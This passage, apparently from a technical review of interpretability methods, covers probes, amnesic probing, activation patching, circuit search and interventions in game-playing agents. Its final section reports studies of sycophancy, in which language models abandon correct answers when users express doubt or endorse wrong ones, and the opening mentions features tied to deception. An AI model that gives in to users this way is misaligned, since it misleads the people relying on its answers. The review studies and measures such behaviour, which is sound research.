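
The flips also do not show that these features control deception. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12 per cent) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4 per cent). The intervention pushed the model towards saying "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The study is a preprint, and its main results come from one layer of one model.

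Reading features off an accurate probe can be misleading, because the top features can depend on the strength of the probe's penalty. One team fitted several logistic probes that differed only in this respect. All were at least 98 per cent accurate on the training data, but the top 30 features of the most heavily penalised probe shared only about 4 with the top 30 of the unpenalised one.

### Decoding a partner's goal

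A 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a small experiment on a more social feature. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach separate goals at the top through three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and the agents lose points if they collide in a corridor.

The author trained a probe to predict from one agent's memory which corridor its partner was heading for. The probe's F1 score combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. The score was 0.344 at the start, about what guessing among three corridors would give, and reached 0.903 by step five.

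To test whether the agent used this information, the author added the probe's vector for a corridor to the agent's memory during play. The agent's longer-term behaviour did not change. The probabilities of its next actions shifted slightly, but only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector (1.35 times as large). The author favours the explanation that the policy uses a different direction from the one the probe found. The derivation above shows this is possible, but the author doesn't test it.

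The injection may have failed for other reasons. The experiment used only one injection strength, and a stronger one might have worked. The agent may also have little use for the information, since it rarely needs to know its partner's goal if it heads straight for its own. And by step five, the partner's position may already reveal its corridor, so the probe could be detecting where the partner is instead of where it intends to go. A probe on the agent's raw observations would help to check this, but the post doesn't report one.

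The two agents also shared the same network weights, and the author worries that the goal could be decodable because of this sharing, not because one agent inferred it from watching its partner. The decoding score started at chance and rose only as the agents moved, which is some evidence against a direct leak. Still, using an agent with its own weights would be a cleaner test.

### Probe directions that steer a Sokoban agent

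Changing a network's activations along some probe directions does change what an agent does. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing network whose memory holds 32 activations per board square in each of its three layers. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

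They then built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. To steer it towards the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, and pushed a box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random vectors of similar length did much worse, succeeding in 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent respectively, but their success was still high enough to show why this control is necessary.

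Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on the same kind of network. They used difficult levels and changed the activations just enough to bring the probe's output to a chosen value. They searched for the best value for each probe, because a small change may have no effect and a large one can make the agent act randomly.

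| What the probe predicts | F1 score (out of 100) | Interventions with the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The average of 49.3 per cent understates the influence of the box directions, because the agent tended to avoid requested moves that would have got a box stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. This raised the success rate to 82.5 per cent for the box directions, but only to 20.7 per cent for the agent's own direction.

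An accurate probe direction can be enough to steer an agent in one situation and have almost no effect in another. The agent's direction steered well for Bush and colleagues, who changed several squares at once, repeated the change at successive steps, and gave the agent a long route that also solved the level. It steered poorly for Taufeeque and colleagues, who changed only the square in question and often asked for a move that would have made the puzzle harder. They suspect that contradictory information in the other squares counteracted the change.

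### When removing a feature changes nothing

Researchers tried to connect probes to behaviour well before these experiments. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing whatever a probe can detect and seeing whether the network gets worse at its task. For one probe with weight vector $w$, this means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

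After one probe's direction is removed, a new probe can often find the same feature along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. Without any removal, it predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly in a setting where the words were visible to it:

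| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
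| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59 per cent expected from guessing, but removing the boundary information did not harm the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the model did not use this information at that layer, perhaps because earlier layers had already processed it. They also found no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to rule one out.

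The conclusion about phrase boundaries is weaker than it looks. When the team hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. In the table, accuracy also always fell more when the team removed more directions. The random control accounts for part of this, but a property that takes up only 22 directions may still seem unimportant because removing so few directions changes little.

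Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested the method on models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They chose examples where the correct answer depends on exactly two features: how the two exchanged phrases are related in meaning, and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation. In one model, removing the relation between the phrases lowered a probe's accuracy from 81 to 40 per cent but left the model's accuracy at 80 per cent. Removing both features also made almost no difference to the model's accuracy.

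They then tried to remove the correct answer itself from the activations. The probe's accuracy fell from 78 to 41 per cent, but the model's accuracy fell only from 80 to 78 per cent. The rest of the model computes its answer only from the altered activations, so these must still have contained the answer in some form. In another model, the same removal lowered accuracy by 16.5 points. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the method removed too few dimensions from activations in which the information was highly redundant. A network may therefore still use a feature even if trying to remove it this way barely changes the network's accuracy.

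They also tried keeping only the directions that the probes had found and removing everything else. Accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the correct answer, the two features combined, or the relation between the phrases. With directions for the effect of the surrounding sentence, it did not rise much faster than with random directions. This test is less vulnerable to redundancy because it removes other copies of the information, but it shows which directions are enough for the task, not which ones the intact network relies on.

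Better removal methods help with only part of the problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) examines two alternatives to repeatedly training probes. Mean projection removes one direction per class, from that class's average activation to the average of the rest, which is far fewer directions than repeated probing removes. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the feature. With either method, later nonlinear parts of the network may still recover the feature from what remains, or the information may bypass the altered layer.

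A null result is more convincing when the same kind of intervention works for another feature in the same network. The Sokoban experiments on difficult levels meet this standard, because changing the predicted direction of a box often redirected the agent, while changing the predicted next box rarely did. In the partner-goal experiment, no injection changed the agent's longer-term behaviour, so it is unclear whether the agent did not use its partner's goal or the intervention was ineffective. Injecting the agent's own goal, which it clearly has to use, would be a good way to find out.

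## How to search for causes by intervening

To find the neurons that make the imitation agent follow an expert, a researcher could carry out a causal search as follows:

1. Choose the components to test, such as the 512 neurons of the agent's belief.
2. Choose what to put in place of a component's activation, such as its value in the other situation of a matched pair.
3. Choose a score for the behaviour, such as the share of spheres that the agent enters in the demonstrated order.
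4. Choose the order in which to test single components and sets, and keep those with the largest effects.
5. Test the selected set again in new situations and compare it with random sets of the same size.

The choice of components can determine what a search finds. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an unrestricted search over the attention heads and neurons of language models, and it selected almost only neurons. GPT-2 medium, for instance, has 24,576 of these neurons but only 384 heads, and the neurons' combined effect was also much stronger. The search found useful mixtures of heads and neurons only after the team grouped all the neurons in each layer into one component.

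### What to put in place of an activation

Let $m(x)$ be the behaviour score in situation $x$, and $h_S(x)$ the activations of a set of components $S$. The effect of replacing these activations with $r$, while the rest of the network runs normally, is

$$E_S = m(x) - m(x;\, h_S \leftarrow r)$$

For a single component, this is the indirect effect defined earlier. The interventions differ in the value of $r$:

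| Intervention | Replacement $r$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | the average of $h_S$ over many recorded situations |
| Resample ablation | $h_S(x_j)$, where $x_j$ is a randomly chosen situation |
| Activation patching | $h_S(x')$, where $x'$ is the other situation of the matched pair |

Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4.8 and 5.2. Zero ablation lowers it by about 5, more than ten times its normal range, so any effect may come from the size of the change. Mean ablation sets the neuron to about 5, which removes its information without disturbing the network much. But a neuron that jumps between two extremes hardly ever takes its mean value. Resample ablation and activation patching avoid both problems because they only insert values that the component has actually had.

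*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this argument against replacing activations with zeros or means. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing reward models, still offers zero ablation when no matched pair is available, but warns that zeros lie outside the normal range of activations.

Resample ablation tends to have a smaller effect than patching. In the earlier example of a used neuron and an unused copy, randomising the used neuron lowered the rate of following from 84 to 50 per cent, because half of the values came from moments when the expert was present. Patching in values only from moments when the expert was absent would lower the rate to 16 per cent.

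Patching also lets the researcher choose which piece of information to change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that deal with the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveals those that deal with the language. Ablating either kind of component could disrupt the answer, so ablation doesn't separate the two.

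### Patching in both directions

A matched pair allows two kinds of patch. Let $x$ be the situation in which the behaviour occurs and $x'$ the one in which it doesn't. A breaking patch, usually called noising, inserts activations from $x'$ into a run on $x$. A restoring patch, or denoising, inserts activations from $x$ into a run on $x'$. Dividing each effect by the total effect gives

$$B_S = \frac{m(x) - m(x;\, h_S \leftarrow h_S(x'))}{m(x) - m(x')}, \qquad R_S = \frac{m(x';\, h_S \leftarrow h_S(x)) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

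Both fractions are 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it has the full effect. In the earlier sycophancy example, the total effect was 0.50 and a breaking patch on one attention head had an effect of 0.15, so $B = 0.15/0.50 = 0.30$. If the restoring patch on the same head raised the probability of a wrong answer by 0.05, $R$ would be 0.10. Barez and colleagues point out that such fractions can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and become unstable when the total effect is close to zero. Pairs of situations in which the behaviour is nearly the same are therefore of little use.

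A breaking patch, like an ablation, tests whether the original activations are necessary for the behaviour, while a restoring patch tests whether they are sufficient to bring it back, given everything else in $x'$. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Breaking patches reveal both the head and the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails if "Peace" is also missing, but restoring the neuron works because its activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Earlier components can therefore be important even when restoring a late component is enough to bring the behaviour back.

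Barez and colleagues define a stricter test of sufficiency, in which the researcher leaves $S$ alone and replaces the activations of every other component under study. If the behaviour persists, $S$ can produce it without the information in those other components.

### When either neuron is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1 when the expert is present and 0 when it is absent. In one network, the agent follows if $A + B \geq 1$, so either neuron is enough. In another, it follows only if $A + B = 2$, so it needs both. Scoring following as 1 and not following as 0 gives these effects:

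| Network | Patch | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Breaking | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | Restoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | Breaking | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | Restoring | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first network has the redundancy described earlier, so ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, while ablating both stops the agent from following. Single restoring patches find each neuron. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes, such patches can identify a component as sufficient even when redundancy makes it unnecessary. In the second network the situation is reversed, and single restoring patches miss both neurons.

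Running both kinds of patch on all 512 neurons takes 1,024 tests and covers both networks, but it can still fail when the two structures are combined. For example, an agent might follow if neurons A and B are both active or if C and D are both active. Breaking any one neuron leaves the other route intact, and restoring any one neuron leaves its partner missing, so no single-neuron test changes the behaviour. Restoring A and B together, or C and D together, brings the behaviour back, and breaking one neuron from each route removes it.

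The interaction between two components is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

For breaking patches, the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ when either neuron is enough and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ when both are needed. Yan and colleagues found such interactions in GPT-2 small, in both directions. In a test of gender bias, the interactions between pairs of attention heads in three of the model's layers were at most about 0.005, while the best sets of heads had effects above 0.1. The interactions between whole layers of neurons, measured on a different dataset, were far larger.

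### Search strategies and their costs

The number of possible tests grows quickly with the size of the sets:

| Sets to test among 512 neurons | Number of tests | Time at one second per test |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 512 | 9 minutes |
| Pairs | 130,816 | 36 hours |
| Triples | 22,238,720 | 257 days |

Testing every possible set would take $2^{512} - 1$ tests, a number with 155 digits, so all practical methods for larger sets skip most of them.

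Testing neurons one at a time and taking the $k$ with the largest effects takes the least compute. This top-$k$ method ignores interactions, so with breaking patches it misses neurons that can compensate for each other.

A researcher could also search from coarse to fine by dividing the 512 neurons into 16 groups of 32, testing each group, and then testing the individual neurons in the groups that have an effect. If two groups do, this takes $16 + 64 = 80$ tests. The search fails if two interchangeable neurons are in different groups, or if one neuron in a group promotes following and another suppresses it equally strongly. For transformers, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream, moving to smaller components, and finishing with path patching, which changes a component's activation only where a particular later component receives it.

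Intervening on the largest components can give a trivial result. Mueller and colleagues note in their survey that all information must pass through a full layer, so replacing the layer's entire output with its output for another input has the same result as changing the input. Similarly, if the imitation agent's policy takes only the belief as input, patching all 512 neurons will necessarily transfer whatever the memory contributes to the next movement.

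A greedy search builds a set one neuron at a time, each time adding the neuron that most increases the set's effect. Growing a set of ten from 512 neurons takes $512 + 511 + \dots + 503 = 5{,}075$ tests. In the network where either A or B is enough, both score zero in the first round with breaking patches, so the search has no basis for picking either. With restoring patches, it picks one of them, and the other then adds nothing.

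Pruning works in the opposite direction. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* presents an algorithm, ACDC, that starts at the network's output and works backwards through its connections. It replaces the activation passing along a connection and checks the score. If the score changes by less than a threshold, the algorithm discards the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and examines the ones that lead into it. Barez and colleagues list among its limitations that the result is sensitive to the threshold and the order of pruning. Order matters in the either-neuron network, for example, because discarding one of A and B makes the other necessary, so the algorithm keeps whichever it tests second.

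Attribution patching avoids separate tests by using gradients. It estimates the effect of a breaking patch on component $i$ as

$$\hat{E}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\,\big(h_i(x) - h_i(x')\big)$$

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when the activation changes slightly, and the term in brackets is how far the patch would move the activation. For each matched pair, two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients, give estimates for every component.

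The estimate can be poor when the score doesn't change linearly with a neuron's value. Suppose the agent needs both A and B and follows with probability $\sigma(10(A + B - 1.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the function a linear probe uses to turn a sum into a probability. With both neurons at 1, setting A to 0 lowers this probability from 0.993 to 0.007, a drop of 0.987. But the curve is nearly flat where both neurons are 1, so the gradient there is only 0.066, and attribution patching underestimates the effect by a factor of 15. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two values of A, a method called integrated gradients, largely solves this problem. With five points, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.991. The method still estimates the effect of each component separately.

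The remaining strategy is to optimise a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how far the search replaces each component's activation. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together, so the search can take interactions between components into account without testing every set of components. However, Barez and colleagues warn that the result can depend on chance and on training settings such as the learning rate.

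### Which methods locate circuits best

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared these strategies on four language models. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. None of them is social. Each method had to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. The team measured how well a circuit $C$ does this by its faithfulness:

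$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the score of the full network, $m(C)$ the score when everything outside the circuit has been replaced, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score when everything has been replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full network. To avoid favouring one circuit size, the team evaluated circuits containing between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the connections and measured the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so the best possible value is 0. They also trained a network with a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked the connections in that circuit above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

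| Method for scoring connections | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
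| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Optimised mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average across all models and tasks, although other methods were competitive. Replacement values from a matched input generally worked better than mean values, partly because the benchmark's final evaluation also used matched inputs.

The exact method's poor results for Qwen are surprising, because it measures the effects that the gradient methods only estimate. The team gives two possible reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of replacing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together. The comparison therefore does not show that gradient estimates are better than exact tests on the same data. Each of 512 neurons can feasibly be tested exactly, so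 the more relevant lesson is that a good ranking of single components can still produce a poor set.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which three teams submitted methods that often matched or beat the earlier ones. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another repeatedly resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept switching between positive and negative. The second method was among the best on many tasks, but it did much worse than the older methods on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where its distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.45, compared with 0.13 or 0.14 for integrated gradients. Checking whether an effect keeps its sign is also easy to do for neurons in an agent.

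### Selecting several components together

Yan and colleagues' method, PGB-CT, optimises a mask to find the set of components, limited in size, with the largest joint effect. A penalty pushes the mask towards few components and away from intermediate values, and the search stops when few enough components have mask values above 0.5.

They tested it on gender bias, using pairs of continuations of which one fits a stereotype about an occupation and the other goes against it. The score is the relative change in the ratio of their probabilities after the intervention, so 0.2 means that the ratio moved 20 per cent towards the continuation that goes against the stereotype. For the attention heads of GPT-2 medium on one dataset, the results were:

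| Method | Score with 10% of heads | Score with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Top-$k$ | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| PGB-CT | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

PGB-CT came close to the greedy search and was 229 times as fast. Yan and colleagues write that it beat top-$k$ for every model and set size, but for Llama-3.2-1B on the same dataset, top-$k$ scored 0.450 with 10 per cent of the heads and PGB-CT only 0.366. The top-$k$ score fell to 0.366 as the set grew to 40 per cent of the heads, which shows that adding components with large individual effects can reduce the joint effect.

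Optimising for a large effect can also select components that reveal little about how the model normally works. When PGB-CT selected neurons instead of heads in GPT-2 medium, its score rose almost exponentially after top-$k$ had levelled off, and the team plotted it on an axis extending to $10^{10}$. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is better at finding critical neurons. But a change in relative probability anywhere near that size could mean that mixing activations from two prompts put the network into a state that neither prompt produces.

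### Confirming the result in new situations

Picking the largest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the effect. Suppose none of the 512 neurons affects following, but each measured effect has random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest will typically be about three standard deviations above zero, or 0.06, which could be mistaken for a small real effect. When the researcher measures that neuron again on new terrains with new sphere orders, the expected effect is zero. The researcher should therefore not use the new situations to choose the set, its size or any threshold.

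Replacing random sets of the same size shows how much damage to expect from replacing any ten neurons. If random sets lower the rate of following by 0.20 on average, a drop of 0.25 for the selected set is unimpressive. If the selected set has a larger effect than each of 99 random sets, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 100. Yan and colleagues used the best of 1,000 random sets, which is a tougher comparison than the average one.

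The score also needs a sensible zero point. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of performance lost when the researcher ablates $S$:

$$1 - \frac{m(x;\, h_S \leftarrow r)}{m(x)}$$

In the test where the expert can go round the cycle in either direction, an agent that ignores the expert still matches its direction half the time. If an ablation lowers the matching rate from 100 to 50 per cent, the necessity score is only 0.5, even though the agent no longer copies the direction at all. Measuring the loss relative to chance, as $(1 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, correctly gives 1.

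### Activations the network never produces

Replacement values that are realistic individually can be unrealistic together. Suppose one neuron is active only when the expert is to the agent's left and another only when it is to the right. Resampling their values from different moments can make both active at once, which never happens in normal play. Taking both values from the same moment prevents this.

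Replacement activations can clash with those of the components that the researcher did not replace. Comparing zero, mean and resample ablation can help detect this. If only zero ablation stops the agent from following, the unusual value of zero is the likely cause. The researcher can also check whether activations in later layers stay within the range found in normal runs.

### Later components that compensate

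When a researcher removes a component, later ones may partly replace its effect. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the score for an answer, and a later head B normally adds nothing but adds 0.7 when A's contribution is missing. Ablating A lowers the score by only 0.3, and ablating B alone has no effect. Ablating both lowers the score by 1.0, which is 0.7 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is 0.7.

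Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for 70 per cent of the lost contribution. The original component is often still detectable in such cases, but a search with a high threshold would miss it.

In compensation, unlike the either-neuron case, B changes only after the intervention on A, so the researcher can detect it by recording the later components during the ablation. The researcher can also hold B at its value from the intact run, which brings the measured effect of A back to 1.0. However, this also blocks any influence A normally has through B, so the measurement leaves out that part of A's role.

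### Patches that open an inactive pathway

A patch along a direction in activation space can change the behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which is called a patching illusion. Suppose neuron U is 1 when the expert goes round the spheres clockwise and 0 when it goes anticlockwise, but the policy doesn't use U. Neuron V is always 0 in normal play, but raising it would make the agent go clockwise. The information that the agent actually uses about the expert's direction is stored elsewhere.

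A researcher now patches along the direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives U and V equal weight. Starting from the anticlockwise run $x'$, the patch replaces only the part of the activations along $d$ with the part from the clockwise run $x$:

$$\tilde{h} = h(x') + \big(d \cdot h(x) - d \cdot h(x')\big)\,d$$

With $h(x) = (1, 0)$ and $h(x') = (0, 0)$, the result is $(0.5, 0.5)$. V is 0 in both runs, but the patch raises it to 0.5, and the agent may now go clockwise. The direction only combines an unused signal with a switch that is normally off, but the patch makes it appear to carry the expert's route to the policy.

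Patching both neurons in full reveals the illusion, because it gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves V at 0. If patching a direction has an effect but patching the complete set of neurons that contains it does not, the direction may be acting through an inactive pathway. Researchers can also check for this by measuring how much each part of the direction varies in normal runs. Methods that optimise a direction for its effect are especially prone to this problem. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues warn that such methods can, in theory, learn concepts that the model does not contain.

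Single neurons can cause a similar problem. Suppose a later neuron is active only when A is high and B is low, and this combination never occurs in normal play. Patching A alone may then activate that neuron.

### General damage

To rule out general damage, the researcher should compare the loss of following with any losses in abilities that do not depend on the expert.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, demonstrated a more specific effect in a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. The tasks shared one intermediate result, and each also needed one of its own. The researchers used masks on the network's weights to locate a circuit for each result, then removed that circuit. Removing the circuit for the shared result destroyed performance on both tasks. Removing the circuit for either task's own result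 destroyed performance on that task and partly reduced it on the other. This partial loss means that the circuits were not perfectly separate.

Barez and colleagues measure specificity by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the sizes of the effects on the target and several control behaviours. If an ablation lowers following by 0.6 and two control abilities by 0.1 each, its specificity is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Equal damage to all three would give 0.33. The number is meaningful only if the scores are on comparable scales and the controls are about as difficult as following. An easy control, such as standing upright, might survive damage that ruins every harder skill.

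### Different sets that fit equally well

More than one set of components may be correct. In the either-neuron network, the behaviour survives when the researcher keeps just A or just B and replaces everything else. A pruning method will return one of the two, and which one it returns may depend only on the order of the tests.

Yan and colleagues' results include a similar case in a real model. When each method chose 20 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, PGB-CT scored 0.115 on a test of gender bias and the greedy search scored 0.116. Of the heads chosen by at least one method, 64 per cent were chosen by both. If each method chose 28 of the 144 heads, they shared about 22.

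Running the search several times, with different orders, starting values and samples of situations, shows which components it selects consistently. But a component selected only half the time may still be one of two interchangeable ones. To find its counterpart, the researcher can search again with the first set ablated throughout. In the either-neuron network, ablating A makes B's effect visible in a single test. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest possible circuit, only one that is sufficient.

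### Agents that act over time

In an agent, an early change alters everything that happens later. If overwriting a neuron's activation makes the agent turn left instead of right, its next observation is different, which changes its memory, its next movement and every later observation. After a hundred steps, the agent may have lost sight of the expert. Almost every neuron's activation then differs from the original run, even if the overwritten neuron has nothing to do with following the expert.

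A fixed-history test prevents this divergence. The researcher records an episode and feeds its observations to the network again. At a chosen time step, they replace the activations of $S$ and compare the policy's preferred movement with the one in the unmodified replay. The simulator does not carry out the new movement. The score could measure how closely the movement points towards the next sphere in the demonstrated order.

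Patching requires a second history that matches the first at every step. In two ordinary episodes, the agent may be in different places by step 500, so the patched activation would transfer information about its position as well as the social information. A better approach is to keep one recorded path for the agent and recompute the laser readings as if the expert had not been there. At each time step, the two histories then differ only in whether the expert is present or was present earlier. The altered history may be unusual, since an agent on its own might never have taken that path, but the navigational information stays the same.

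The researcher also has to decide how long the change should last. Overwriting the belief only as it enters the policy tests its effect on the current decision. Overwriting the memory itself, so that the change carries over to the next step, tests whether the network stores the information there for later use. A neuron might matter in only one of these tests.

A full-episode test repeats the intervention at every step and lets the agent move. To reduce noise, the researcher runs the intact and altered agents on the same terrains, with the same sphere positions and the same expert. This test measures the behaviour the researcher wants to explain, including whether the agent can repeat the route after the expert has left. But the results also include indirect effects. For example, an agent that becomes slower may fall behind, lose sight of the expert and stop following, even though the neurons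 that control following still work.

The two tests can therefore disagree. A fixed-history test may show that an ablation turns the agent by only one degree per step, which looks negligible but adds up to 90 degrees after 90 steps if nothing corrects it. A large change at one step may not matter in a full episode, because the agent sees the expert again and corrects its course. If only the full-episode test shows an effect, the researcher can restore the neurons after 50 steps and move the agent back beside the expert. If the agent then resumes following, it had probably just lost contact with the expert, but this does not show whether the ablated neurons served movement or following.

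Fixed-history tests also need much less computation. Testing 512 neurons in 100 episodes of 1,800 steps each takes 92,160,000 simulator steps. Testing them at 1,000 recorded moments takes 512,000 evaluations of the policy, which is 180 times fewer. Once the recordings exist, these tests don't need the simulator. It therefore makes sense to screen all the neurons with fixed histories first, in both patching directions, and then run full episodes with the best candidates, their combinations and random sets of the same size.

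## Probes and interventions on sycophancy in language models

Researchers have combined probes and interventions more directly on sycophancy than on any other social behaviour. Four studies look for the attention heads behind it, using the two methods in different orders. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) selects heads with probes and then steers them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranks heads by how much their average output changes when the user is wrong, then tests the top heads with patching and ablation. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) ablates heads one at a time and compares the results with the heads' attention patterns. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) patches every head first, then uses probes to find out what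 information the important heads carry.

### Four versions of the behaviour

The studies measure different things. Genadi and colleagues ask Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The user then expresses doubt ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?") without proposing another answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model changes to incorrect ones.

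Chen and colleagues compared models' answers to four-choice science questions with and without the user endorsing a wrong answer. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 32.8 per cent of the questions this model could otherwise answer reliably, it changed its answer when the user endorsed a particular wrong option, for at least one of the three wrong options. The analysis used only questions where this happened.

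In Pandey's prompts, the user always states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. The prompts come in pairs that differ in whether the user is right. The study covers twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Jain and colleagues wrote 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager praising a project with obvious flaws. They told Gemma-2-9B-it to respond as a warm person, an approval-seeker, someone who fears conflict, or a neutral person.

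| Study | What differs between the situations | Ranking of heads | Interventions on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | whether the model gives up its correct answer | probe accuracy | steering |
| Pandey | whether the user is right or wrong | change in average output | patching, zero and mean ablation |
| Jain and colleagues | which persona the model plays | effect of ablation | zero and mean ablation |
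| Chen and colleagues | whether the user states an opinion | effect of patching | patching, zero ablation |

### Steering the heads that a probe selects

Genadi and colleagues labelled each dialogue by whether the model gave in, and trained linear probes on the residual stream, the outputs of the neuron layers, and each attention head. In Gemma-3, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6 per cent accurate, and the best probe on a neuron layer was 97.3 per cent accurate. Probes were highly accurate on only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers.

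They then steered the model away from sycophancy by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations. For the heads, they tried several strengths and several numbers of top-ranked heads. The sycophancy rates on TruthfulQA were:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
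| Probe's direction in the heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe's direction in a neuron layer | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe's direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

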